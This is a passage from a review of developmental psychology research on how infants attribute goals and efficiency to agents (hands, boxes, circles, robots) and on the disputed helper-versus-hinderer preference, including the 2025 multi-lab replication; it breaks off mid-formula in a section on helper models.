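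The effect depended on contact. When the fingers stopped two centimetres short and the ball lit up half a second later, infants looked equally long at both reaches. Liu and colleagues then ran a preregistered replication with 52 infants, in which the researchers did not know which films each infant was watching. With contact, infants looked at the curved reach for 12.2 seconds and the direct one for 7.8. Without contact, looking times again did not reliably differ.

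Liu and colleagues suggest that lighting up a ball is easier to understand than picking it up because a touch followed at once by a light looks like simple cause and effect, whereas an infant who has never grasped anything can't see how fingers hold a weight. This would also explain an odd result from an earlier study, in which infants who had worn sticky mittens came to expect direct reaches after a barrier was gone, even though they had practiced without barriers. They are unlikely to have learned about detours from the mittens alone.

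However, three-month-olds may not have a full expectation of efficiency. They might only notice that something has vanished from the path of a familiar reach. This experiment can't rule that out, because the control group's barrier also disappeared but had never been in the hand's path.

### What an agent will pay for

An efficient agent takes the route to a goal that requires the least effort. But people also choose between goals, and the effort they put into reaching one suggests how much they want it. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested whether infants use effort to judge how much someone wants a goal.

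Twenty-four infants watched a circle that could approach a square or a triangle. The circle jumped over a low barrier to reach the square but turned back from a medium one. It jumped over a medium barrier to reach the triangle but turned back from a tall one. At test, the two targets stood at equal distances from the circle on flat ground. Infants looked longer when the circle went to the square (28.4 seconds) than when it went to the triangle (21.8 seconds). The circle had reached each target equally often and turned back from each equally often, so infants could not have been relying on the number of visits.

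Liu and colleagues explain this with a rule about how agents choose. An agent picks the action with the highest utility:

U = R − C

where R is the reward of the outcome and C is the cost of the action. In their own illustration, an agent will pay a cost of 3 for something worth 5 (a utility of 2) and pass up something worth 1 that costs 2 (a utility of −1). The cheaper action loses, so the rule goes beyond a preference for short paths.

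An observer can also use the rule in reverse, reasoning from actions back to goals and values, which researchers call inverse planning. Suppose crossing the low, medium and tall barriers takes 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, and turning back has a utility of 0. The circle will cross the low barrier to reach the square but not the medium one, so the square is worth between 1 and 2. It will cross the medium barrier to reach the triangle but not the tall one, so the triangle is worth between 2 and 3. If reaching either target on flat ground takes 0.5 units of effort, the triangle offers a utility of at least 1.5 and the square at most 1.5, so the circle should choose the triangle.

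Taller barriers also required longer and faster jumps, so infants might have been responding to distance or speed. In a second experiment with 24 infants, the circle climbed ramps of different steepness instead. In a third, with 32, it jumped over gaps of different widths, so it never had to climb higher for the triangle. Infants again looked longer when it chose the target it had worked less for:

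| How the circle paid | Chose the lower-value target | Chose the higher-value target |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping barriers | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Climbing ramps | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Jumping gaps | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

None of these results is very strong alone. The p-values lie between 0.015 and 0.019, and the last two experiments used one-tailed tests, which make significance easier to reach. But all three effects were in the same direction, and Liu and colleagues preregistered the last experiment. The pooled difference was 0.42 standard deviations.

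Infants may subtract costs from rewards, or they may need only a rough rule that an agent prefers whatever it has worked harder for. Of the computer models that Liu and colleagues compared, only one that included general concepts of cost and reward could account for both these results and earlier ones. Still, the infants in these experiments needed only to rank two targets. That is more than Feiman and colleagues' seven-month-olds seemed to do, since they learned little about the toy that an actor left alone. It also comes closer to attributing a preference in the full sense, because the infants used past choices to predict a new one. Beliefs play no part in it, because the circle could always see both the obstacle and the target.

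### Copying a strange way to light a lamp

Andrew Meltzoff reported in 1988 that 14-month-olds will copy an adult who switches on a light by leaning forward and touching a box with her forehead. A week after watching her, 67% of them tried it themselves. This is puzzling if infants care about efficiency, because they could have used a hand.

Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, suspected that infants had copied the adult because her hands were free. Infants might have reasoned that she could have used her hands and must have had a reason not to. In their version, the woman said she was cold and asked for a blanket. She held it around her with both hands for one group of infants, and draped it over her shoulders, leaving her hands free, for the other. She then lit a lamp with her forehead. A week later, 9 of the 13 infants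 who had seen her hands free used their heads, compared with 3 of the 14 who had seen them occupied. (The paper prints 75% and 27%, but the counts and the test statistic it reports fit 69% and 21%.) The team published the finding in *Nature* a year later as *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (2002), and it became a standard example of infants judging whether an action is sensible.

The details fit this account less well. Every infant touched the lamp with a hand at least once, and 9 of the 12 who used their heads had already lit it by hand, so they knew the easier method worked. Gergely and colleagues suggest that these infants were trying to find out what was special about using the head, or reminding the woman of her trick. Either is plausible, but a principle of efficiency alone would not predict that infants would use their heads after lighting the lamp by hand.

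Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues, in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, argue for a simpler explanation, perceptual distraction. A woman clutching a blanket is an unusual sight, and infants who are looking at the blanket may take in less of what she does with her head. The original experiment provides some evidence against this. Of the 11 infants who did not copy the woman whose hands were occupied, 6 pointed at her when they came back, often smiling or giggling. Gergely and colleagues take this to show that the infants remembered the head touch, though they may have remembered only the odd sight of a woman in a blanket.

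A further explanation is motor ease. Eydam (2017), in *Development of Social Learning in Infants and Young Children*, compares the rational account with several others, including an ideomotor one, in which seeing a movement prompts infants to make it if they can match it to a movement of their own. Leaning over a table is easier with hands free for balance, so infants may find it easier to match the woman whose hands were free than the one whose hands were wrapped in a blanket. On this account, infants don't need to consider why the woman used her head. With only 27 infants and these two conditions, the original study can't separate the three explanations, so it is weaker evidence for an expectation of efficiency than the barrier experiments are.

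### Looking ahead to the cheaper path

If infants use efficiency to predict what an agent will do, they should look along the efficient path before the agent takes it. The evidence for this is much weaker. Twelve-month-olds in a study by Ganglmayer and colleagues did not look ahead to the goal in its new place, and two-year-olds have done so inconsistently.

Experience seems to guide infants' gaze more than any general principle does. According to *Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions*, infants look ahead to the target of a grasping human hand from about seven months, but do so for a mechanical claw only a few months later. They also predict an action better when they can perform it themselves. A principle of efficiency should apply to the claw as much as to the hand, unless infants don't at first see the claw as an agent.

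Some results do suggest that infants expect agents to act efficiently. In one eye-tracking test, 14- to 16-month-olds saw an agent that could reach two identical outcomes, one with less effort than the other. They looked more often towards the easier one, and not merely because it was more eye-catching. This agrees with looking times in *Better Together* (2024), where 14-month-olds looked for 10.3 seconds when an agent took the harder of two ways to the same goal, and for 8.1 seconds when it took the easier one. Infants may be able to compare effort when both options are in front of them, yet expect an agent to repeat a path they have watched it take several times. That would fit most of the findings, but it needs a direct test with toddlers.

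### Efficient ways of finding out

Some actions serve only to find something out. For example, a bus passenger glances at the doors to see which exit to use, though the glance brings her no closer to either. Varga and Kovács (2025) asked whether 14-month-olds understand such actions. According to the CEU Cognitive Development Center's *Research Summary*, the infants watched a cartoon character that always picked a duck over a fish. The two animals then hid in separate boxes, and the study tested whether the infants expected the character to look for information about where the duck was.

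Varga's doctoral thesis, *Intuiting Informavores* (2024), reports that infants looked longer when a character sought information despite already knowing where its goal was than when an uncertain character did so. They also expected a character to explore a new object rather than a familiar one. In the experiment on efficiency, the character could choose between two actions that took equal effort, and infants looked longer when it chose the less informative one.

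In the barrier task, an efficient agent reaches the same goal with less effort. Varga's task extends this idea of efficiency to learning more with the same effort.

The results are also hard to explain with the teleological stance as Csibra and Gergely first described it, which refers only to reality as the infant sees it. The duck is in the same box whether or not the character knows where it is. Infants who expect only an uncertain character to look for information have to track what each character has seen, or at least which one is ignorant. They don't have to attribute a false belief to either. Varga also tested whether infants represent the possibilities that an uncertain agent has in mind, but the result was inconclusive.

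## Which non-human things infants treat as agents

In Woodward's task, infants expected a hand to keep reaching for the same toy, but did not expect this of a rod or a claw. Putting a glove on the hand removed the expectation, even at twelve months. Yet nine-month-olds expected the circle that jumped over the barrier to take the sensible path, though it had no hand or face. Luo and Baillargeon (2005) reported in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?* that five-month-olds attribute goals to a box. Those infants were younger than the ones who had failed with the claw, so age can't explain the conflict.

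On one account, infants first see goals in familiar human actions, especially grasping, and extend the idea to other things as they gain experience. A five-month-old should then see a goal in a grasp but not in the movements of a box. On the other account, infants have an abstract notion of an agent from early on and apply it to anything that shows the right signs. They should then see a goal in the box's movements as readily as in the hand's. On this view, they saw no goal in the claw's movements because the claw lacked some sign that the box had. This account is hard to refute unless its supporters say in advance which signs matter.

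### Moving without a push

In Luo and Baillargeon's study, infants watched a box repeatedly approach one of two objects. After the objects swapped places, infants looked longer when the box approached the object it had not approached before. They showed no such difference if only one object had been present during the earlier approaches. Hernik and Southgate note that later studies found this second result in infants from 3.5 to 12.5 months, with both people and non-human agents, so infants seem to need the same evidence of a goal from a box as from a person.

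The box moved by itself, and David Premack had proposed in 1990 that infants treat anything that moves by itself as acting intentionally. Infants are sensitive to such motion. According to *When shapes are more than shapes*, newborns a few days old orient towards shapes that seem to move on their own. In *Infants' Rapid Learning About Self-Propelled Objects*, Markson and Spelke showed seven-month-olds one wind-up toy animal that moved by itself and another that an experimenter moved by hand. When both toys were still, the infants looked longer at the one that had moved by itself, and they could remember which was which for 15 minutes.

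However, an infant can think that an object has its own source of motion without thinking that it has a goal. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* describes an experiment in which five-month-olds saw a box move by itself. They were not surprised when it then reversed direction, stayed put when something hit it, or hung in mid-air when a hand let go. Infants were surprised by these events if they had seen the box move only when a hand pushed it. They may have thought the self-moving box had something like an engine inside it.

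In *The role of behavioural cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy*, Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007) examined how self-propulsion affects whether infants attribute a goal to an object. They showed 83 twelve-month-olds a yellow circle that rolled up to a red one, after which the red circle travelled straight across the screen to a blue one. For half the infants, the red circle left at the moment of contact, as if the yellow one had knocked it. For the others, it paused for half a second first, so it seemed to set off by itself. A barrier then appeared in its path. Infants who thought the red circle was trying to reach the blue one should expect it to jump, while those who saw only a knock should expect a collision. In a third film, the red circle hopped with no barrier there, which fits neither interpretation.

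The infants who saw a knock looked about equally long at all three films. They did not seem to expect even that a ball would run into the thing in front of it. The infants who saw the pause looked longer at the pointless hop, but treated the jump and the collision alike. Biro and colleagues suggest that the red circle could have been either approaching the blue circle or getting away from the yellow one, though they admit that they thought of this explanation afterwards. They also found that infants who looked much longer at the hop than at the jump also looked much longer at the hop than at the collision (r = 0.825), which suggested that individual infants had not settled on one of these goals. But part of that correlation arises because both differences use the same infant's looking time at the hop. The experiment shows that self-propulsion changes how infants interpret an ambiguous movement,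 but not that it leads them to attribute a particular goal.

Self-propulsion isn't necessary either, at least by twelve months. In another experiment by the same team, the yellow circle visibly knocked the red one into the air, and the red circle flew over barriers of different heights, just clearing each one. When the barrier was gone, 42 twelve-month-olds looked longer at the same arc as before than at a straight path. This experiment had no control group. An earlier one that did found the same result in both nine- and twelve-month-olds, but in that experiment the circle flew in from off screen, so infants could not see what had set it off.

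When one circle knocks another across a screen, infants respond to the second circle as if it had a goal. The circle has no goal, so their response is evidence only about how infants interpret movement. The same applies to their responses to boxes and to the robots in later experiments.

### Reaching the same end in different ways

Signs of self-propulsion can conflict with signs of a goal. Biro and colleagues give the example of a film in which one disc chases another. The disc in front changes speed and direction unpredictably, while the one behind follows at a constant speed. The disc in front is the agent if the criterion is erratic, self-generated movement, but the chaser is the agent if the criterion is adjusting one's path to reach something. Without that second criterion, the chaser could be taken for an object like a heat-seeking missile.

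The clearest evidence for the second kind of sign comes from a 2005 experiment in which Kamewari and colleagues showed infants of six and a half months a person, a humanoid robot or a moving box going around an obstacle to reach its goal. Infants attributed a goal to the person and the robot, but not to the box. This looked like good evidence that young infants attribute goals only to people and things that resemble people.

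Csibra noticed that the box had never varied its approach. In his own version, it went around the obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. In *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants*, Csibra (2008) reports that infants of the same age did attribute a goal to this box. He concludes that variability is the single most important behavioral cue to a goal-directed agent. He and his colleagues had already named variation as a cue in 2003, so the idea was not made up to fit this result.

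Experiments with other objects show a similar pattern. Biro and Alan Leslie (2007) had a wooden rod approach a toy in Woodward's task. Older infants attributed a goal to the rod if it moved by itself and had a visible effect on the toy. Six-month-olds did so only if the rod also varied its approach. Luo and Baillargeon's box fits this pattern too. *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* (Király, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2003) describes a version presented at a conference in 2002, in which the box moved irregularly and reached its target by different routes. Luo and Baillargeon's study is therefore weaker evidence for self-propulsion than its title suggests.

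| What infants saw | Age in months | Seen to move by itself | Varied its approach | Goal attributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claw grasping a toy | 6 | No | No | No |
| Rod acting on a toy | 6 | Yes | No | No |
| Rod acting on a toy in varying ways | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Box rounding an obstacle on one side | 6.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Box rounding it on either side | 6.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Box approaching one of two objects | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

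The last two columns match closely, but this is based on few experiments, and the two studies of a box at an obstacle come from different laboratories.

Variation may matter because it suggests that an object has a goal. Király and colleagues compare an object that always does the same thing to a dripping tap, whose drops fill the sink, though nobody would think that is their goal. But varied routes also separate the end of a movement from its path, much as moving the toy does in the reaching experiments, so an infant might only be learning what stays the same from one trial to the next, with no idea of a goal.

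A control condition from 1999 is evidence against this simpler explanation. Nine- and twelve-month-olds watched a circle jump higher or lower to match the height of a block, always landing in the same place. The jumps served no purpose because the block hung in the air and left the direct path open, and the infants formed no expectation about what the circle would do next. Variation seems to help only if it makes sense as a way of reaching a destination. The simpler explanation could still be right for the younger infants, whom this condition didn't test.

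Infants may even come to expect that an object will not adapt. In a 1998 experiment that Király and colleagues describe, a shape kept taking the same path although a more efficient one was open. When a change in the layout opened a new, more efficient path, twelve-month-olds looked longer if the shape took it than if the shape kept to its old path.

### Having an effect

Csibra and his colleagues also proposed that infants look for a change caused by the action. The hand or claw in Woodward's experiments touched the toy and stayed there without changing anything, whereas people normally pick something up to move or use it.

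Király and colleagues repeated the back-of-hand touch that had failed in Woodward's laboratory, except that the hand pushed the toy to a new spot after touching it. At test, 12 of 16 eight-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds looked longer when the hand pushed the other toy. Only 7 of 16 six-month-olds did, but the three age groups did not differ reliably, so one can't conclude much from the youngest group's failure. The two toys were alike in color, size and texture, which may have made them hard for six-month-olds to tell apart. Jovanovic and colleagues later used toys that differed more and found the effect at six months.

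Woodward offered a simpler explanation, that infants may have been surprised just to see the other toy move, because only one had moved during habituation. But Jovanovic and colleagues also had a claw pick up a toy and carry it to a new place, and six-month-olds still formed no expectation about which toy the claw would take next, even though the toy's movement was just as visible.

An effect can therefore help infants see a goal in an unfamiliar movement, but apparently not when the actor is unfamiliar and never varies what it does. An effect may also help them see a goal in the reach of a gloved hand. In Liu and colleagues' study, three-month-olds watched an actor wearing a glove and expected the actor to reach efficiently for a ball that lit up.

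Király and colleagues think infants attribute goals to a hand more readily than to a claw because they have often seen hands adapt to circumstances. They also think infants attributed a goal to the grasp in Woodward's original study, which showed neither variation nor an effect, because they remembered what usually follows a grasp. This is plausible, but it brings their view much closer to the account that starts with people, since it uses familiarity with hands to explain some of what the abstract cues were supposed to explain.

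### Faces and things that respond

Faces attract infants from birth. Csibra reports a study in which 15 of 17 newborns, one to five days old, looked longer at a face looking at them than at one looking away. A face can also influence what infants expect of an object. When seven-month-olds saw a ball and a furry, animal-like creature moving about together, they expected the creature, but not the ball, to be able to move by itself. But infants evidently don't need a face to attribute a goal, since the box, the rod and the circles had none.

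An object can also seem like an agent to infants because it responds. Susan Johnson and colleagues found in 1998 that twelve-month-olds will follow a non-human object's "gaze", looking where it turns, if it has reacted to their own movements and sounds. Beier and Carey (2013) found that when infants instead watch an object respond to somebody else, whether they treat it as an agent depends on the context of the exchange. They conclude that this involves a separate mechanism.

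In 2004, Shimizu and Johnson used a faceless oval object in Woodward's task. Infants did not attribute a goal to the object when it only moved by itself. They did when it also responded to events and turned on its axis before approaching its target, which looks to adults like making a choice. Because Shimizu and Johnson added both features together, it is impossible to tell which one mattered.

Csibra thinks infants look for signs of direction whenever something seems to be communicating with them, and follow those signs without considering what it sees or wants. He would therefore not count gaze following as goal attribution. He adds that people with autism attribute goals to animated shapes much as other people do, but often have difficulty with eye contact and gaze. If people can have one ability without the other, an infant who follows the gaze of a responsive blob is not necessarily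 attributing a goal to it.

### Robots

Robots combine these cues in ways that people and boxes don't. Kamewari's results suggest that infants of six and a half months attribute goals to a humanoid robot, but it is unclear how much its human shape mattered. Király and colleagues, who cited the work before its publication, describe the robot only as unfamiliar and moving on four wheels, and they counted the results as evidence that infants attribute goals to things unlike people. To separate the effects of shape and behavior, researchers would need to make the robot and the box move in exactly the same ways, including with varied movements.

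In a 2002 study by Movellan and Watson, ten-month-olds treated a clearly mechanical robot as a communication partner when it responded to them. This does not show that infants learn from a robot as they would from a person, because an infant might turn to look where the robot turns without connecting its movement with any object.

Unfinished actions are a harder test because the child has to infer a result she has never seen. In 1995, Andrew Meltzoff showed 18-month-olds a person trying and failing to do something with an object. When given the object, the children completed the action instead of copying the failure. They did not do this after watching a mechanical device make the same movements. However, Johnson and colleagues found in 2001 that 15-month-olds completed the unfinished actions of a non-human agent that had a face, moved by itself and responded to them. The children in Meltzoff's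 study may have responded differently to the device because it lacked these features, not because it was a machine. But Johnson's agent had all three, so the study doesn't show which ones a robot would need to get the same response. The task also reveals little about younger infants, since 12-month-olds fail it even when the model is a person.

### What experience contributes

The findings with the boxes are hard to explain if infants must recognize something human before they can see a goal. The idea that infants understand an action by matching it to one they can perform has a similar problem. *Goal representation in the infant brain* reports that an area in the infant brain's anterior parietal region encodes the goals of actions that infants can't carry out themselves. Woo and colleagues' three-month-olds, who could not yet reach, also seem not to have needed such a match.

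Infants learn which things are likely to have goals. Biro and colleagues cite two studies in which infants first saw an actor's appearance paired with goal-directed behavior and later attributed a goal based on the appearance alone. This saves time because an infant can recognize a hand at once but has to watch an unfamiliar object for a while to see whether it adapts its behavior. It would also explain why infants with months of experience with hands need fewer cues to attribute a goal to a hand than to a claw.

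Researchers who favor an abstract notion still disagree about how it works. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) hold that infants identify a new thing as an agent before they can work out what it wants. Biro and colleagues think infants don't need this first step and see a goal in any movement that is an efficient way to some end, whatever is moving. The experiment with the knocked circle supports Biro and colleagues, because only the circle's efficient path suggested that it was an agent. But those infants had spent a year watching things move, so five- or six-month-olds would provide a better test.

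## Whether infants prefer helpers to hinderers

Infants who can see a goal in the movements of a box or a circle might also notice when someone helps or hinders that object. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) tested this with a puppet show at Yale University, reported in *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants*. Nearly all the infants reached for the puppet that had helped, and many psychologists took this as evidence that moral judgment begins to develop in infancy. Other laboratories have had mixed success in repeating the result, and the largest study so far, in 2025, found no preference.

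### The climber on the hill

*The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the show. The main character was a "climber", a red wooden disc with large plastic eyes that pointed up a hill. It climbed a shallow slope easily, wiggled on a landing, and then tried a steeper slope. It got a third of the way up on its first attempt and two thirds on its second, slowing as it went up and speeding up as it came back down, so that it seemed to struggle and fall. On the third attempt, a second character either came from below and bumped the climber up to the top, or came from above and bumped it down to the bottom. When it reached the top, the climber bounced up and down for several seconds.

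Infants watched the two endings in alternation until they habituated, then chose between the helper and the hinderer. Fourteen of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

Pushing the climber up the hill helps it only if it wants to reach the top, and would hinder it if it were trying to get down. So an infant who likes the helper because it helped must have worked out the climber's goal and noticed which of the other two characters helped achieve it. This is a lot to expect at six months, because the climber never gets to the top by itself, and even 12-month-olds fail Meltzoff's test of whether infants can tell what a person was trying to do. The infants watching the climber do have one advantage, since every helping scene ends with it at the top.

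Hamlin and colleagues also tested whether infants just like things that push upwards. They took the eyes off the climber and left it lying still until one character pushed it up the hill or the other pushed it down. Only 6 of 12 ten-month-olds and 4 of 12 six-month-olds chose the character that pushed the climber up.

In another experiment, infants chose between one of the original characters and a neutral one, which moved along the same path but never touched the climber. At each age, 7 of 8 infants preferred the helper to the neutral character, and 7 of 8 others preferred the neutral character to the hinderer. This suggests that infants are both drawn to helpers and put off by hinderers, though each group had only eight infants. The infants sat on their parents' laps, and in the main experiment nobody asked the parents to close their eyes during the choice, so a parent could have unintentionally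 influenced which character the infant reached for. But the six-month-olds' parents did close their eyes in the experiment with the neutral character, and those infants chose as consistently as the rest.

Hamlin and colleagues also measured what infants expected the climber to do. The climber moved to sit beside either the helper or the hinderer, and ten-month-olds looked longer when it approached the hinderer (4.96 seconds, versus 3.82 for the helper). Six-month-olds showed no reliable difference. They had all reached for the helper, yet they did not seem to expect the climber to like the helper. Hamlin and colleagues conclude that infants can evaluate others before they can work out how someone else evaluates them. The same pattern would appear if the six-month-olds had chosen the helper for a reason unrelated to the climber's goal.

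### The bounce at the top

In 2012, Damian Scarf and colleagues proposed that infants might have reached for whichever character they associated with bouncing, which infants enjoy. The climber bounced at the top of the hill after the helper's push, but never after the hinderer's. Scarf and colleagues also suggested that infants dislike collisions. Together, these two ideas can explain all of the 2007 choices. Infants preferred the neutral character to the hinderer because only the hinderer collided with the climber. The helper collided with the climber too, but the bounce made up for it. In the control with the eyeless block, there were pushes in both directions and no bounce, so infants had no reason to prefer either pusher.

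Scarf and colleagues made their own version of the show and varied when the climber bounced. When it bounced at the top, 12 of 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. When it bounced at the bottom, after the hinderer's push, infants preferred the hinderer, and when it bounced in both places, they showed no preference. With no bounce at all, 7 of 8 chose a neutral character over the helper. Infants who cared about the climber's goal should have preferred the helper in all four conditions.

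Hamlin and colleagues replied that infants may not have understood what this climber wanted. Its loose pupils fell downwards, so it looked down the hill for much of the show. It moved up and down at the same fast speed, with no sign of struggle. It also kept climbing between the helper's bumps and set off downhill before the hinderer had touched it. If infants could not tell that the climber wanted to reach the top, they could not have preferred the helper for its help, and might have based their choice on the bounce instead.

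Hamlin then tested the two explanations against each other with 98 infants between 6 and 11 months old. One group watched the original films and another watched Scarf and colleagues' films, and the climber bounced at the top in both. Hamlin made new films for the other two groups. One group saw the climber look uphill but never bounce, and the other saw it bounce at the top without its gaze fixed uphill.

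| Films | Climber's eyes fixed uphill | Bounce at the top | Chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | 20 of 24 |
| Scarf and colleagues' | No | Yes | 9 of 24 |
| New | Yes | No | 19 of 25 |
| New | No | Yes | 12 of 25 |

Infants preferred the helper when the climber looked uphill, whether or not it bounced, so the bounce can't be the whole explanation, at least with these films. But infants who saw Scarf and colleagues' films did not prefer the helper, although a bounce at the top had produced that preference in Scarf's laboratory. Hamlin therefore failed to replicate the rival result. The difference between the results for the two sets of new films was only just significant (p = 0.04).

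It is also surprising that the eyes mattered so much, because the climber in the new films struggled uphill in exactly the same way in both conditions, and infants readily attribute goals to circles and boxes without eyes. Loose eyes may be worse than none because they point away from where the climber is heading. Hamlin suggests testing a climber without eyes, which would show whether movement alone is enough.

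Another lean explanation is that infants may have reached for the helper because it seemed to imitate the climber. The helper goes up as the climber tries to go up, while the hinderer moves the opposite way, and infants like people who copy them or move in time with them. Neither the block control nor Hamlin's new films rules this out. The block never tried to go anywhere, so neither character could imitate it, and in the new films infants might have noticed the climber's efforts more when its eyes pointed the way it was trying to go.

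### Repeating the experiment elsewhere

Researchers have tried to replicate the finding with the hill scene and two others from Hamlin and Wynn's later work, in which a puppet struggles to open a box or drops a ball. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) summarise the results in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* One team used the hill scene with children aged 12 to 24 months and found no preference for the helper. Another tried the box scene twice and also found none, although 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper in the original study. With the ball scene, one team found a clear preference in children between one and three years old, and another found a weaker one at 15 to 18 months but none in younger infants.

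Many of these teams had changed the procedure in ways that might matter, so Schlingloff and colleagues used animated films that Brandon Woo and Hamlin had made. They also sent Hamlin recordings of 24 pilot sessions and began the experiment only after she confirmed that the procedure was close enough to her own. In the films, the climber stood still after reaching the top, so bouncing could not explain a preference for the helper. Of 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months, 16 chose the helper.

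Woo and Hamlin had used the same films in their own laboratory, where 23 of 32 infants chose the helper. Two samples of this size can easily differ by seven infants by chance. Schlingloff and colleagues calculated that their result was about 4.6 times as likely if infants have no preference as if every possible strength of preference were equally likely beforehand. They describe this as moderate support for no effect. A modest preference could still have produced their result by chance. If 64% of infants truly preferred helpers, about one in fourteen experiments with 32 infants would find 16 or fewer choosing the helper.

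Six showings of the hill films may also have been too few. Infants' looking time fell by only 22%, well short of the usual standard for habituation. But infants whose looking time fell more were no more likely to choose the helper, and Woo and Hamlin had also shown the films a fixed number of times.

Margoni and Surian (2018), in *Infants' evaluation of prosocial and antisocial agents*, combined 26 published and unpublished studies and found an overall preference for characters who help, give or share. The preference did not vary reliably with age, or with whether infants watched cartoons or real events. Scenes of giving and taking produced larger effects than scenes of helping and hindering.

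Margoni and Surian also found signs that the published results are too favorable. In experiments with 16 infants, the numbers choosing the kind character suggested that some unsuccessful experiments had never been published. As Schlingloff and colleagues point out, the meta-analysis also found larger effects in studies by Hamlin and her collaborators than in studies by independent laboratories. Hamlin's laboratory may run a delicate procedure more skillfully, or something in its procedure may encourage infants to choose the helper. Tan (2024), in *Prosocial evaluation*, has since added newer studies to the same data, and the two analyses estimate that between 58% and 68% of infants prefer the kind character.

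### The study in 37 laboratories

In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca and colleagues (2025) report a preregistered multi-lab replication of the hill experiment. Hamlin was a co-author. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old, a range that covers both ages in the 2007 study, and analyzed data from 567.

In the social condition, infants saw one character help a climber and another hinder it, and 49.34% chose the helper (consistent with 187 of 379 infants). In the nonsocial condition, the characters pushed an inanimate object up or down a hill, and 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up (consistent with 105 of 188). Neither percentage differed reliably from chance or from the other.

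Lucca and colleagues describe their results as evidence against a preference for helpers in the hill experiment. They think the preference is weaker than the early work suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist.

The analysis left out 451 infants, or 44% of those tested. Experiments that require infants to make a choice usually exclude many of them. Schlingloff and colleagues excluded 37% of their infants, and Hamlin excluded 38% in one of her 2015 experiments and 32% in the other. Exclusions could hide a preference only if the excluded infants favored the helper much more than the rest did, and there is no obvious reason why they would have.

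The tests of the hill now look like this:

| Test | Age in months | Chose the helper | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlin and colleagues, live show | 6 and 10 | 26 of 28 | 93% |
| Hamlin, original films | 6 to 11 | 20 of 24 | 83% |
| Hamlin, new films with eyes fixed uphill | 6 to 11 | 19 of 25 | 76% |
| Woo and Hamlin, animated films | Not given | 23 of 32 | 72% |
| Schlingloff and colleagues, same animated films | 14 to 16 | 16 of 32 | 50% |
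| Lucca and colleagues, social condition | 5.5 to 10.5 | 187 of 379 | 49% |

The first four rows come from laboratories where Hamlin worked, and the last two come from other laboratories or from many laboratories at once. The share also falls as the samples get larger.

### Explaining the missing preference

The simplest explanation is that infants have no preference for helpers, but this doesn't by itself explain the 2007 result. If infants chose at random, 26 or more out of 28 would choose the helper less than twice in a million experiments. Luck and selective publication can't plausibly produce that, so if infants don't prefer helpers, something else in the original experiment must have drawn them to the helper, such as the bounce or a cue from the parents.

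Infants might instead have a real but weaker preference. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis that starts from the failed multi-lab replication, pools 181 results from 4,036 infants up to 32 months old. It estimates that 64% prefer characters who help, comfort or act fairly, plus or minus about three or four percentage points. Its tests detected no publication bias, but larger studies reported smaller effects. This pattern would appear if small studies were more likely to be published when they succeeded, so the 64% may well be too high.

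The meta-analysis's estimate is too high for the hill scene. Lucca and colleagues tested 379 infants and estimated that 49% prefer the helper, with a margin of error of about five points either way. The true figure could therefore be as high as about 54%, but a preference that slight would take a laboratory more than 1,200 infants to have a good chance of detecting. The meta-analysis includes other scenes, such as sharing and comforting, and infants may respond more to some of these than to a climber on a hill.

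A third possibility is that infants show a weaker preference when they watch films instead of live shows. Lucca and colleagues used films so that every laboratory would present the same events, and they cite earlier evidence that films produce smaller effects. Margoni and Surian found no such difference, but *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, which compares more studies, reports one. But in Hamlin's 2015 study, infants watched the hill events on a television, and about four in five chose the helper when the climber looked uphill. Films may therefore weaken the preference, but they are unlikely to remove it by themselves.

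Finally, the infants may not have understood that the climber wanted to reach the top, and researchers can't tell from their final choice whether they did. The nonsocial condition doesn't settle this, because infants who missed the climber's goal would respond the same way in both conditions, and so would infants who understood the goal but didn't care who helped. Researchers could distinguish these two groups by first testing whether the same infants look longer when the climber, once free to move, heads away from the top.

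The null result is weak evidence about whether infants attribute goals to others. To choose the helper because it helped, an infant has to recognize the climber's goal, recognize that the helper furthered it, like the helper for that, and remember which character was which when a stranger holds out two cardboard shapes. If infants fail at any of these steps, they will choose at chance. The evidence from reaching and from efficient paths doesn't depend on the later steps, so the null result doesn't affect it. The null result does remove a separate argument, that infants must understand goals at six months because they judge others by them.

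### What the helper meant and knew

Infants could judge a helper by what it achieved or by what it was trying to do. In experiments by Hamlin's group, summarised by Schlingloff and colleagues, infants in their first year preferred characters who helped on purpose to ones who helped by accident, and accidental hinderers to deliberate ones. They also preferred a character who had tried and failed to help to one who had tried and failed to hinder. Infants may be less sensitive to intentions when they predict how others will behave. In a different laboratory, 12-month-olds expected a climber to approach a character that had successfully helped it, but had no such expectation if the help had failed.

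In 2013, Hamlin, Tomer Ullman and colleagues tested whether the helper's knowledge matters to infants. Ten-month-olds watched a puppet repeatedly grasp one of two toys while two other puppets looked on. Barriers then blocked both toys. One onlooker lifted the barrier in front of the toy the puppet had been choosing, and the other lifted the barrier in front of the toy it had ignored. Infants preferred the first onlooker. Infants had no preference if the other two puppets had been absent earlier and so could not have known which toy the first puppet liked, or if only one toy had been there at first, so that the first puppet had not shown a preference.

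Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues explained this pattern with a computational model that extends the rule about rewards and costs from one agent to two. In simplified form, a helper chooses the action with the highest value of

U(helper) = α × E[U(other)] − C

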